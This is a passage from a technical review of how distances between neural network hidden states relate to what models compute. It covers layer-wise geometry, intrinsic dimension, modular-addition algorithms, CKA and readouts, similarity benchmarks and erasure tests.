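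At the last layer, the correlation with shared attributes rose early in training, to nearly 1 in some models, and later declined. The correlation with the labels kept rising. In larger models, the correlation with shared attributes rose higher and then fell further, so a shortage of space in the hidden state doesn't explain the early grouping by meaning.

These correlations need care because the references overlap. If the 800 contexts are divided equally among the eight labels, one pair in eight has the same label and shares both attributes, half of all pairs share one attribute, and the rest share none. The correlation between the two references is then

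$$\frac{0.25-0.75\times0.125}{\sqrt{0.4375\times0.1094}}\approx0.71$$

So a completely collapsed network would still have a correlation of 0.71 with shared attributes. *Structure Before Collapse* therefore repeats the analysis using only pairs with different labels, for which the label reference is constant. The correlation with meaning still rises and then falls.

The other two languages are closer to real ones. In one, the final word depends on the classes of both the subject and the verb, and some classes are much more common than others. In the other, brackets mark a tree that determines which earlier word restricts the final one. The early rise appears in both, but the later decline is weaker in the bracketed language, especially in models with hidden states of only 8 or 16 numbers.

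The label geometry is usually strongest in the layers near the output. In the colour and shape language, the earlier layers can still reflect meaning after the last layer has shifted to reflecting the labels, which fits the three stages. In the other two languages, the upper layers often reflect both meaning and labels strongly. These models trained for 10,000 passes over the same data, whereas language models train on most texts only once or a few times and may never reach collapse.

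### What the token vectors already contain

Even before the first layer, the learned token vectors reflect much more than spelling, so the early layers contain more than the identity of the tokens, although they are called "input-like". *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* examines these vectors in 153 saved versions of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B. It compares the distances between words with people's similarity ratings and with groupings by part of speech, dictionary tags and verb class.

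In Pythia, the correlations with the syntactic groupings peaked after about 15% of training and then settled somewhat lower. The correlation with similarity ratings levelled off earlier. As a control, the study sorted words at random into groups of the same sizes as the verb classes.

The vectors end up reflecting similarity more than relatedness. In the final version of Pythia, distances between them correlated at 0.56 with ratings for pairs chosen for similarity, such as "car" and "truck", and at 0.21 for pairs that are only related, such as "car" and "road". For GloVe, an older set of word vectors, the figures were 0.59 and 0.50. Because the vectors already reflect word meaning, a correlation with meaning at layer 1 is not evidence that layer 1 computed anything.

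The syntactic correlations may have declined after 15% of training because word frequency took up a larger share of the distances, rather than because the vectors lost syntactic information. Words of similar frequency kept moving closer together over the same period. In OLMo, the correlation with part of speech kept rising.

Word frequency also affects which items are safe to use. Among the 1,000 most common words, only the top 100 ended training with no trace of their random starting positions. For rarer words, some of the distance in the early layers is left over from initialization and has no meaning.

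### Neighbours and dimension across depth

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) looked for stages without first choosing a property to look for. At each layer they estimated the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly how many numbers it takes to specify a hidden state's position among its neighbours.

Their estimate uses only the distances $r_{i1}$ and $r_{i2}$ from each input to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a line, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the nearest. In 20 dimensions there is so much room just beyond the nearest neighbour that the second is typically only 3.5% further away. If the points are evenly spread at this scale, the most likely dimension for $N$ inputs is

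$$d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln(r_{i2}/r_{i1})}$$

Most of Valeriani and colleagues' results are for proteins and images. For proteins they used ESM-2, a family of transformers trained to fill in missing amino acids, and for images they used Image GPT, which is trained to predict the next pixel. They averaged the hidden states over all positions in each input.

In the largest ESM-2 model, the dimension rises to about 32 in the first third of the layers, drops to a long plateau at values between 5 and 7, and rises again toward the input's dimension at the end. About half of each protein's nearest neighbours change from one layer to the next in the first 40% of the layers, while more than 90% stay the same on the plateau.

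They then checked whether a protein's ten nearest neighbours were distant evolutionary relatives, which have similar structures but very different sequences. They left out close relatives, so sequence similarity is unlikely to explain the results. The share of neighbours that were distant relatives rose from zero to about 0.8 on the plateau, then fell to 0.4 in the last hidden layer. In the largest Image GPT, the share of neighbours from the same image class peaked at 0.35 about 40% of the way through the network, where the dimension has a local minimum.

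This is the clearest support for the three stages. The pattern depends on training, since the dimension profile of an untrained Image GPT is flat. Valeriani and colleagues gave only preliminary results for text. Llama 2 70B had a more complicated profile, with three peaks and two minima, and neighbouring sentences matched best in sentiment at the first minimum.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, then studied five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters and 32 layers each. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection of texts. In four models, the dimension has an early peak that starts around layer 6 or 7 and mostly ends by layer 20. In OPT, the oldest of the five, the peak runs from layer 17 to 23.

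When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens in each collection, the dimension stayed low in every layer. Shuffling is a useful control because it keeps the frequency of every token and removes only grammar and coherence. In the layers where the dimension of unshuffled text peaks, one can also infer little from a passage's nearest neighbour about which passages were close together in the first layer.

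They also compared layers with RSA and neighbour overlap, but neither gave interpretable results. CKA did, and it broadly agreed with information imbalance, their main measure. A researcher who had tried only RSA, the plain correlation of distances, might have concluded that there was no pattern.

### Is meaning at the peak or after it?

The two teams disagree about where meaning appears. Valeriani and colleagues place it in the low-dimensional layers after the peak. Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers on each layer and found that accuracy on tests of grammar and meaning is at or near its best in the peak layers. They suggest that the difference may be partly due to their methods, since they used last tokens and trained classifiers while Valeriani and colleagues used averages and nearest neighbours.

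The results may not conflict. Suppose hidden states vary in 30 independent ways at the peak, and one of them is sentiment. A classifier can pick out that direction, but the nearest neighbours also depend on the other 29. If a later layer keeps sentiment and drops most of the rest, nearest neighbours will more often share the same sentiment, while the classifier does no better than before. This matches Cheng and colleagues' finding that classifier accuracy stays nearly level after the peak. Distance correlations behave more like nearest neighbours, so they should rise late even if the information was available earlier.

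Cheng and colleagues also report that models with an earlier peak predict text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the peak's starting layer and the average prediction error. But the 15 data points come from only five models, each tested on three collections of text, and OPT's unusually late peak may account for much of the correlation.

Changes during training give some independent support. Cheng and Antonello (2024) found in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* that a first phase, in which the model combines words into larger meanings, takes up fewer layers as training continues. They also found that a layer's intrinsic dimension closely tracks how well its hidden states predict people's brain responses to language.

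### Late layers and what the model must output

Hidden states from a model's middle layers are often more useful than those from its last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used each layer's hidden states for 32 tasks that involve classifying, clustering and ranking texts. On average, the best layer was near the middle and beat the last by 2 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. Some of that lead could be luck, because the comparison picks the best of many layers, but luck is unlikely to produce a 16-point lead averaged over 32 tasks.

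In four of the five image transformers that Skean and colleagues tested (ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE), accuracy at recognizing objects kept rising up to the last layer. Only AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image as a language model predicts the next token, was most accurate in its middle layers. Skean and colleagues conclude that predicting the next element creates the middle peak.

ESM-2, a protein model, fills in missing amino acids instead of predicting the next one, yet the share of distantly related proteins among a protein's nearest neighbours halves in the last layers. BERT fills in missing words, and its syntax scores also decline in the last layers.

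A simpler explanation is that the last layers represent whatever the model has to output. ViT is trained to predict the object's class, which is also what the test measures, so its last layer should do best. Image GPT outputs pixels and ESM-2 outputs amino acids, so their last layers don't have to represent the abstract property. DINOv2 doesn't reconstruct its input, and MAE uses a separate decoder for reconstruction. But BEiT reconstructs masked patches and still improves up to the last layer, so this explanation is incomplete too.

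In language models, Cheng and colleagues found that a classifier's ability to tell which of 1,000 words occurs in a sentence drops sharply in the layers leading up to the peak in dimension, then recovers in later layers. The recovery probably occurs because the model is preparing to output a specific word.

### Compression or expansion in the middle?

Skean and colleagues describe the middle of a language model as a bottleneck, while Cheng and colleagues describe it as an expansion. They measure different things. Cheng and colleagues compare thousands of passages, with one hidden state for each. Skean and colleagues compare the tokens within a single text, using the entropy

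$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the tokens' total squared length that lies along the $i$-th main direction. In Pythia, this entropy dips in the middle layers. A model could easily make the tokens of each text more alike while spreading different texts further apart.

Some of the dip may also come from massive activations. With values like those in LLaMA2-7B, the first token of a 100-token text would contribute about 98% of the total squared length. The entropy would then be close to zero no matter how the other 99 tokens were arranged. Skean and colleagues found that the dip appears mainly after a step's output joins the residual stream, which is where massive activations persist. They didn't test this explanation, but removing the first token and recomputing the entropy would test it.

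### How much depends on the items and the measure

| Study | Models | Property | Where it is strongest | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrupała and Alishahi | BERT | Overlap of syntax trees | Layers 15–22 of 24 | Halves |
| Valeriani and colleagues | ESM-2 | Distant protein relatives | Long middle plateau | Halves |
| Valeriani and colleagues | Image GPT | Image class | About 40% of depth | Falls |
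| Cheng and colleagues | Five language models | Grammar and meaning tests | From the dimension peak onward | Nearly level |
| Skean and colleagues | Language models | 32 text tasks | Near the middle | Lower |
| Skean and colleagues | Four image transformers | Image class | Last layer | Still rising |

These studies use "middle" for layers from about 20% to more than 90% of a model's depth, so the term can't be used to predict where a new property will appear. Whether scores fall in late layers also depends on the measure: those based on distances or neighbours tend to fall, while those from trained classifiers often stay about the same.

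The choice of items can matter even more. Wolfram and Schein fed their models 2,048 random strings of letters, digits and punctuation. The early and late layers mostly grouped strings by their last few characters, so strings ending in "Uc" were neighbours, but the middle layers did not. This partly fits the three stages, but random strings contain nothing abstract for the middle layers to represent.

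On ordinary web text, distances in the middle layers can reflect superficial similarities. For one article about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B shared seven of the ten nearest neighbours among 2,047 other texts. The neighbours had little to do with climbing, but many of them ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. Llama's layer 10 lies within the range where Cheng and colleagues found the abstract phase in a closely related model. This is only one article, but it shows how reading only the last token can make the end of a text dominate the distances, even in layers that contain abstract information.

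Wolfram and Schein also compared Gemma 2 9B with a version trained to follow instructions. On web text, the two models had similar neighbours at all corresponding depths. Their late layers differed much more on prompts that gave instructions, so a comparison using only web text would have understated how much this training changed the geometry.

Some properties can be found only by combining layers. Shai and colleagues had to concatenate the activations from all layers to find the belief states of their XOR process, so distance correlations computed one layer at a time could have been low at every layer of that transformer.

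## How distances and computation can come apart

Carefully chosen inputs, several distance measures and an untrained baseline prevent many misreadings of a layer profile, but the arrangement of a layer's hidden states is still an unreliable guide to what the network computes with them. Two networks can arrange their hidden states alike while using different features or methods, or arrange them quite differently while computing exactly the same function. Most of the evidence comes from small networks, and much of it compares one network with another, so some of it applies only partly to comparing a layer with a reference distance.

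### Different features, similar distances

*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2023) named two effects that make distances a poor guide to computation. In the mimic effect, two systems use different features of their inputs but have nearly the same pattern of distances between their representations of those inputs. In the modulation effect, the agreement between the same two systems depends on which inputs are chosen.

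Their simplest demonstration uses points in a plane and two formulas for the similarity between hidden vectors:

$$k_1(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2\sigma^2},\qquad k_2(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

In a system that follows $k_1$, similarity depends only on the distance between two points, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls with distance. In a system that follows $k_2$, similarity depends only on the angle between the points, measured at the origin. The underlying functions have little in common, since the one for $k_2$ maps every point onto a circle of radius 1 and the one for $k_1$ maps each point to infinitely many coordinates.

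For the points (4, 0), (5, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 5), with $\sigma=2$, the two sets of similarities correlate above 0.999 because points in different clusters are both far apart and at right angles. For (1, 0), (0, 1), (5, 4) and (4, 5), the correlation drops to −0.33, although neither system has changed. The first two points are close together but at right angles, while each is far from the other two but at a smaller angle to them.

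The same thing can happen in trained networks. Dujmović and colleagues trained the image network VGG-16 to sort photographs into ten classes. They trained a second copy on the same photographs with one extra pixel in each, whose position indicated the class. This copy classified perfectly with the pixel and performed near chance without it, so it had learned nothing useful about the objects. The normal network performed the same with or without the pixel.

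They chose the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them followed the distances between classes in the normal network. On photographs with the pixel, the correlation between the two networks' distances was then close to the ceiling, which is the correlation between two normally trained networks. It was much lower when they instead used positions unrelated to the normal network's distances. On photographs without the pixel, the correlation was low in every case.

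A small patch had the same effect in a comparison with recordings from monkeys' visual cortex. A network that used only the patch matched the recordings as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs.

These experiments show that this can happen but not how often, because Dujmović and colleagues chose the positions to produce the match. In their last experiment, which was less contrived, they placed the pixels according to a hierarchy of categories, with animate things near one another, faces near other faces, and so on. They used no brain data to choose the positions, yet the resulting network matched human brain scans as well as a normally trained one did. Many properties of natural inputs follow such a hierarchy. Cats and dogs, for example, resemble each other in colour, texture and shape more than either resembles a ship.

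Dujmović and colleagues still recommend comparing a system with distances that come from an explicit hypothesis, because nobody knows which features produce the distances in a brain or a large network. Using such a reference does not remove the mimic effect. The distances in the network with hierarchical pixels should also correlate with reference distances based on the categories, even though the network uses only the pixel's position in the image. Testing it on images without the pixel would show that it depends on the pixel.

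### Features with equal roles but unequal variance

A network can also compute two features equally well while one of them accounts for most of the distance between its hidden states. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to produce two separate outputs from lists of 32 binary inputs. The easy output copied one input, and the hard output was 1 if an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The networks got both outputs right on every new list.

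*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up written for neuroscientists, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance at the last layer before the outputs, while the hard one explained about 5%. Yet this layer has to make both features available to the same kind of linear step.

The effect on a correlation of distances is even larger than these percentages suggest. Suppose each feature is 1 for half of the inputs and has its own perpendicular direction, and set the total variance to 1. A feature with a share $s$ of the variance then adds $4s$ to the squared distance between two inputs that differ in it. That is 2 for the easy feature and 0.2 for the hard one. Half of all pairs differ in each feature, so these contributions have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The correlation between squared distance and the hard feature is therefore at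 most

$$\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{1^2+0.1^2}}\approx0.10$$

and any other variation in the hidden states lowers it further. A researcher who saw 0.10 for one feature and almost 1 for the other would probably conclude that the layer is about the easy feature, although the network needs both.

Each digit of a binary sum is an XOR, the same kind of function as the hard feature, so the binary addition network could compute the digits in directions with little variance while its distances mainly followed value. Decoder layer 3's correlation of 0.889 with value distance shows how most of the variance is arranged, but it doesn't rule out a carry algorithm in the remaining variance.

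Lampinen and colleagues traced the imbalance to two causes. One is that networks usually learn simple features first, and features learned earlier take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but didn't eliminate it. The other cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in more ways. For example, it can compute XOR as "at least one but not both" or as "only the first, or only the second", which need different intermediate results. The imbalance disappeared when the researchers trained on the hard feature first and also counted the variance of every pattern of its inputs.

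They then compared networks that had learned different pairs of features, using Euclidean distances and Pearson correlations. Two networks that computed the same odd-or-even features could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only simple features. Cosine distance gave similar results. In the follow-up, a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature.

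These results also make the noise ceiling, the limit estimated from the agreement between training runs, harder to interpret. If every run computes a hard feature but represents it differently, averaging over runs removes most of it. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a hypothesis can then reach the ceiling while omitting something every run computes.

Transformers have similar biases, but simpler features don't always explain more variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained encoder-decoder transformers to classify several parts of a string of letters, one after another. Just before the output, features explained more variance if they were simpler or came earlier in the answer. On strings of nested brackets, however, maximum nesting depth explained the most variance at the end of the encoder, while a simple fact about the first bracket explained the most at the end of the decoder. Some image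 networks with residual connections favoured shape over colour, although colour was easier to learn. The variance a feature explains is therefore a poor measure of its importance.

### Two ways to add on the same circle

Different algorithms can start from identical geometry. Modular addition wraps around at a fixed number, so on a 12-hour clock 10 + 3 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that small transformers do modular addition by rotating around a circle, and confirmed this by removing the relevant frequencies from the network and checking the effect.

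Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a similar network can use the same circle in another way. Their networks added numbers modulo 59. In both kinds of network, the token vector for a number $a$ lies on circles of the form

$$E_a=(\cos wa,\ \sin wa),\qquad w=\frac{2\pi k}{59}$$

where $k$ is the number of times the numbers 0 to 58 wind around the circle.

The Clock algorithm is the one that Nanda and colleagues described. It adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates of the two vectors, and attention can do this. The result is the point

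$$(\cos w(a+b),\ \sin w(a+b))$$

The Pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two vectors. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, on the line through the centre at half the sum of the angles:

$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b)=\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

Further steps, which need only absolute values, turn this into

$$\left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|(\cos w(a+b),\ \sin w(a+b))$$

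This vector points in the same direction as the Clock's but is shorter when the operands are far apart on the circle. If they are exactly opposite, like 1 and 7 on a 12-hour clock, their midpoint is the centre and the vector has no direction. A Pizza network combines several circles with different values of $k$, so that operands nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

Clock and Pizza start from the same circle, so distances between token vectors can't distinguish them. Even after the addition, cosine distances on one circle would be the same because they ignore length. Euclidean distances would differ, but only if the inputs include unequal operands. When the operands are equal, $a-b$ is 0 and the two formulas give the same vector, so an analysis limited to equal operands, like Maltoni and Ferrara's, would miss the difference at this step under any distance measure.

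Zhong and colleagues distinguished the algorithms by their outputs and gradients. A gradient measures how a small change in a token vector affects the score for an answer. The Pizza algorithm averages the two operands' vectors, so a small change to either has the same effect. The cosine similarity between the two operands' gradients averaged 0.99 in a network without working attention and 0.33 in a standard transformer. The score for the correct answer also depended strongly on $a-b$ in the network without working attention, as the Pizza formula predicts. This dependence was much weaker in the transformer.

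As a further check, they reduced the token vectors in the network without working attention to a single circle and used each formula to predict all the network's output scores. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance, and the Clock formula explained 75%. If they had tested only the Clock formula, they might have taken 75% as good evidence for the wrong algorithm.

Some of their networks used neither algorithm and placed the numbers on lines or more complicated curves. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that a recurrent network also learns to add by rotation, and that interfering with the relevant frequencies in its weights lowers its accuracy. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies the various solutions, but it also recounts earlier findings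 that different architectures use different numbers of frequencies and that changing the training settings changes the circuit. These findings are compatible with a single algorithm because one abstract description can cover several circuits.

### The same function, different distances

Circular codes can also make distances look unrelated in networks that use the same algorithm. The network without working attention had circles with $k=17$ and $k=3$, among others. One network could use only the circle with 17 turns, and another only the circle with 3. Both circles give each of the 59 numbers its own position, and the Clock algorithm works on either, so the two networks could use the same algorithm and give the same answers. But over all pairs of numbers, the distances on the two circles correlate at only about −0.06.

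Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, describe an even simpler case. The inputs are directions on a circle, and the network has four neurons whose preferred directions are 90° apart. For a stimulus at angle $x$, neuron $i$ has the activity

$$h_i(x)=\max\bigl(0,\ \cos(x-\theta_i)\bigr),\qquad \theta_i=90^\circ(i-1)+\varphi$$

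The offset $\varphi$ turns all four preferred directions together. Nothing about the inputs favours one offset over another.

A linear readout recovers the stimulus exactly at any offset, as long as its weights are rotated by the same offset. At most two neurons are active at once, and their preferred directions are perpendicular, so their activities are the stimulus's coordinates along those two axes. Multiplying each activity by a unit vector in that neuron's preferred direction and adding the results gives the stimulus.

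The distances, however, depend on the offset $\varphi$. For stimuli at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° and an offset from 0° to 90°, the dot product of two hidden states is $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$ if their stimuli are neighbours and 0 if they are opposite. Each hidden state has length 1, so the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their dot product. Neighbours are therefore $\sqrt{2-\sin2\varphi}$ apart, and opposites are $\sqrt2$ apart whatever the offset.

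| Offset | Distance between neighbours | Distance between opposites | Correlation with the angle between stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.41 | 1.41 | Undefined |
| 1° | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 15° | 1.22 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 45° | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1 |

At offset 0 all six distances are equal, so the correlation is undefined. At 45° the hidden states form a square, and their distances have exactly the same order as those on the circle. The table also shows that a correlation of 1 can mean little with so few inputs, because an offset of 1° produces one even though the distances differ by less than 1%.

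With more stimuli, the offset matters much less. With eight, spaced 45° apart, the correlation with the angle between them is 0.85 at offset 0 and 0.92 at 22.5°. If the stimuli cover the circle densely and evenly, the offset no longer affects the correlation, because changing it only changes which stimulus gets which hidden state, and the set of angles to the other stimuli is the same from every point on the circle.

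Comparing one network with another is harder, because different offsets still give different distance matrices. For the four stimuli, CKA between networks with offsets of 0° and 45° is only 0.82, although both networks recover every stimulus perfectly. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth add that Cui and colleagues' correction, which subtracts the effect of input similarity, cannot in general remove this dependence on the offset.

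The effect shrinks quickly as neurons are added, provided that each still responds to half of the circle. When the number of neurons $n$ is a multiple of four, the cosine similarity between neighbouring stimuli varies with the offset over a range of

$$\frac{2}{n}\tan\frac{\pi}{n}$$

This is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. A transformer has thousands of coordinates per hidden state, but the problem can still be significant if neurons respond to a narrower range or if training reduces the effective number of neurons. In one of Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth's networks, 15 neurons gradually lined up along four directions. In others, a penalty on activity silenced all but four neurons.

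They also trained 1,000 networks to compress and reconstruct 180 rotated copies of one handwritten character. Among networks with 15 active neurons, the size of a network's offset had a correlation of 0.76 with the similarity between its representations of two fixed rotations, but only 0.03 with its reconstruction error. CKA between two networks fell steadily as the difference between their offsets grew.

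The argument fails when a task breaks the symmetry. Suppose the network has to separate horizontal directions (0° and 180°) from vertical ones (90° and 270°). At offset 0°, the four hidden states are equally far apart, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and a linear readout can divide them in any way. At offset 45°, they form a square, and a linear readout cannot separate one pair of opposite corners from the other. The distances correctly reflect this difference. Ordinary numbers from 0 to 127 also lack the circle's symmetry because they have a smallest and a largest value, so the argument does not apply directly to the binary addition network.

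### What distances imply about linear readouts

The tetrahedron and the square are examples of a more general connection between distances and readouts. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) derived this connection for several common similarity measures in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They start with two sets of hidden states for the same inputs and a target, which is any list of numbers to read from the states. They find the best linear readout for each set, with a penalty on large weights, measure how well the outputs of the two readouts agree, and average this agreement over random targets. With a suitable penalty and scaling, the average equals linear CKA.

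This explains how CKA can be 0.82 for two four-neuron networks that perform the same task. The average covers every way of labelling the four stimuli, including horizontal versus vertical, which a linear readout can recover from only one of the networks.

When a layer is compared with a single number per input, the average reduces to one target, the number itself. Let $X$ be the matrix of hidden states, with one row per input, and $y$ the list of numbers, both with their averages subtracted. Then

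$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\lVert X^\top y\rVert^2}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert y\rVert^2}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator grows with the covariance between the number and each coordinate, and the denominator grows with the total spread of the hidden states.

This formula implies that CKA can never exceed the $R^2$ of an ordinary linear regression on the same inputs. A high CKA with value therefore guarantees that a linear readout can recover value well from those hidden states, though this is only informative when there are more inputs than coordinates. A correlation of distances can exceed $R^2$. For numbers on one full circle, the correlation was 0.63 and the $R^2$ was 0.61.

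A feature can have a low score even when the hidden states encode it. In Lampinen and colleagues' networks, a linear readout recovers the hard feature perfectly, but the variance of everything else makes its score small. Harvey and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two sets of hidden states remain after the best possible rotation or reflection. If that distance is small, the best readouts from the two sets must agree on average, but they may also agree closely when it is large, especially if the difference between the sets is spread over many dimensions.

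The defence therefore applies only to what a later layer could extract with a linear step. To test whether any layer does extract it, and what the feed-forward steps then do with it, a researcher has to change the hidden states.

Representations can also be compared by the information they hold instead of their geometry. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations as similar if, once either is known, the other adds nothing about the input. By this definition, all offsets of the four-neuron network are similar, as Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth's argument requires. But any other code from which the input can be recovered also counts as similar to them, no matter how scrambled it is.

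Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so every intermediate result is present but unreadable without the key. A system can therefore calculate correctly even when neither distances between its internal states nor a linear readout of them would reveal any structure. Homomorphic encryption is very slow, which may be one reason to expect trained networks to use simpler codes.

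### Do similarity scores follow predictions?

Experiments can show how often these failures matter in practice. The ReSi benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues applies six tests to 24 similarity measures, using networks that process graphs, text or images. One test checks whether, among networks that differ only in their random seeds, pairs with more similar last-layer representations also make more similar predictions. Another uses groups of networks trained on data with an added feature that reveals the correct label, and the feature's reliability varies between groups. A good measure should rate two networks from the same group as more similar than two from different groups.

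The table gives results for one network and dataset of each type. The text network is BERT, which classified film reviews as positive or negative. The prediction columns show Spearman correlations, and the shortcut columns show scores where 1 means the groups are perfectly separated.

| Measure | Predictions, graphs | Predictions, text | Predictions, images | Shortcut, graphs | Shortcut, text | Shortcut, images |
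|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

RSA, which correlates distances, clearly carries some information about predictions, at least for graphs and text. For text it leaves most of the differences in predictions unexplained, and for images the correlation of 0.12 is not statistically significant. RSA tracks differences in overall accuracy even less well, with correlations of 0.32 for graphs, −0.23 for text and 0.06 for images. No measure was best on every test. For language models, Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or the statistic called distance correlation.

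The perfect shortcut scores for images differ from the one-pixel results, where a network that relied on a shortcut looked almost the same as a normal one, because the two studies used different inputs. Klabunde and colleagues measured similarity on test data with randomly assigned shortcuts, so networks that relied on them arranged the inputs differently from networks that didn't. Dujmović and colleagues found high agreement only when the pixel was present and its positions followed the normal network's distances. On text, RSA scored only 0.47 even with randomized shortcuts, so a researcher comparing two versions of BERT could easily miss that one of them relies on a shortcut.

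## Testing whether the model uses the structure

Later layers don't necessarily use a property that is reflected in the distances between a layer's hidden states, and they can use properties that those distances barely reflect. Researchers can test which of these properties later layers use by changing the hidden states and checking what happens to the output.

### Tracking fields the task doesn't need

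Badger (2022), in *Small Language Models for Tabular Data*, found both cases in small networks that read rows of a table as strings of characters. Each row described a delivery, with fields such as the time, the amount and the number of deliverers. In one task the answer was ten times the value of one field, so the network could ignore the rest. Badger measured the L1 distance between the hidden states of many pairs of rows and plotted it against the difference between the rows in one field. In a fully connected network, the hidden distances tracked differences in the field the task needed, but also in two fields it didn't need.

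The fields may be correlated with one another. If two normally distributed fields correlate at 0.9, the absolute differences between rows in one field correlate at about 0.78 with those in the other, so a layer that held only the needed field would seem to represent both. If the fields correlate at 0.5, the figure is only 0.22. Badger didn't report these correlations. Shuffling the unneeded columns among the test rows would check for this problem, because any correlation with the shuffled values would have to come from the network's response to them. That response might still not be learned, since layers with random weights also preserve much of the similarity between input strings.

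Badger also hid parts of the input and measured how much the output changed. For most rows, hiding the field that determined the answer changed the output most. The network therefore relied mainly on that field, even though the distances between its hidden states tracked other fields.

A transformer encoder gave the opposite result on a harder task, which combined four fields using a sine, a product and a division. Distances between its hidden states showed little relation to differences between the answers, yet a network Badger trained without the encoder was much less accurate. The network with the encoder computed its prediction as a weighted sum of the encoder's final coordinates, so whatever it got right must have depended on position along a single direction. Variation in all the other directions also affects the distances, and could easily obscure their relation to the answers.

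### Erasing the sum from the addition network

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed the erasure test on BERT. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. But erasing this information from BERT's last hidden states did not make its word predictions worse (94.2% correct, against 94.0% before). Across six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance to the predictions was only 0.085, though six is a very small sample.

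Maltoni and Ferrara ran an erasure test on decoder layer 3 of their addition network, where the distances follow value most closely:

1. They trained a linear regression to predict the sum from the layer's hidden states. Its root-mean-square error was 0.28, on sums from 0 to 254.
2. They removed the direction that the regression uses. If $w$ is the regression's list of weights, this changes each hidden state $h$ to

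$$h' = h-\frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

and the regression then gives the same prediction for every input.

3. They trained a second regression on the changed states and removed its direction too.
4. They put the changed states back into the network, ran the remaining layers and checked the answers.
5. As a control, they repeated the removal with random directions.

The share of completely correct sums fell from 100% to 0.13%. With random directions it stayed at 100%.

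This supports the claim that later layers need information about the sum that is linearly readable at layer 3. These layers can still attend to the encoder's output, which contains the digits of both operands, but they evidently don't recompute the sum from it.

The test doesn't show that layer 3 holds a quantity, because a sum is also a weighted sum of its own digits:

$$r_0+2r_1+4r_2+\dots+128r_7$$

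A linear probe could therefore predict the sum perfectly from a layer that keeps every digit on its own axis. If those axes have equal length and each coordinate is 0 or 1, erasing the probe's direction lowers the highest digit's coordinate from 1 to 0.25 or less. A later layer that treats anything above 0.5 as a 1 would get every sum of 128 or more wrong, about half of all sums. So a network that adds by carrying digits could also do badly on this test.

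The test also doesn't show how the sum got into layer 3, so it can't show that the network computed it by regression. It doesn't show that the distances themselves matter either, because later layers could read the sum along one direction no matter how the hidden states are spaced along other directions.

An accuracy of 0.13% is also suspiciously low, because always answering 127, the most common sum, would be right for 0.78% of all operand pairs. The changed states may therefore have pushed the later layers toward wrong answers, as well as removing information. The projection sets $w\cdot h$ to zero for every input, and this layer may never produce that value. Setting $w\cdot h$ to its average instead would erase the same information while changing the states less.

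The random control is also weak. On average, two random directions contain 3% of the variance of a 64-number hidden state, or 0.4% if the researcher joins the states of eight positions. The directions that predict the sum probably contain much more. A stricter control would remove two directions that contain as much variance but don't predict the sum.

### Erasing too much or too little

Removing one property can damage others. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the erased property back to the model as an explicit label and retraining the output step. If accuracy recovers, losing that property is enough to explain the drop in accuracy. Maltoni and Ferrara did not run this control, so their projections may also have removed information that correlates with the sum.

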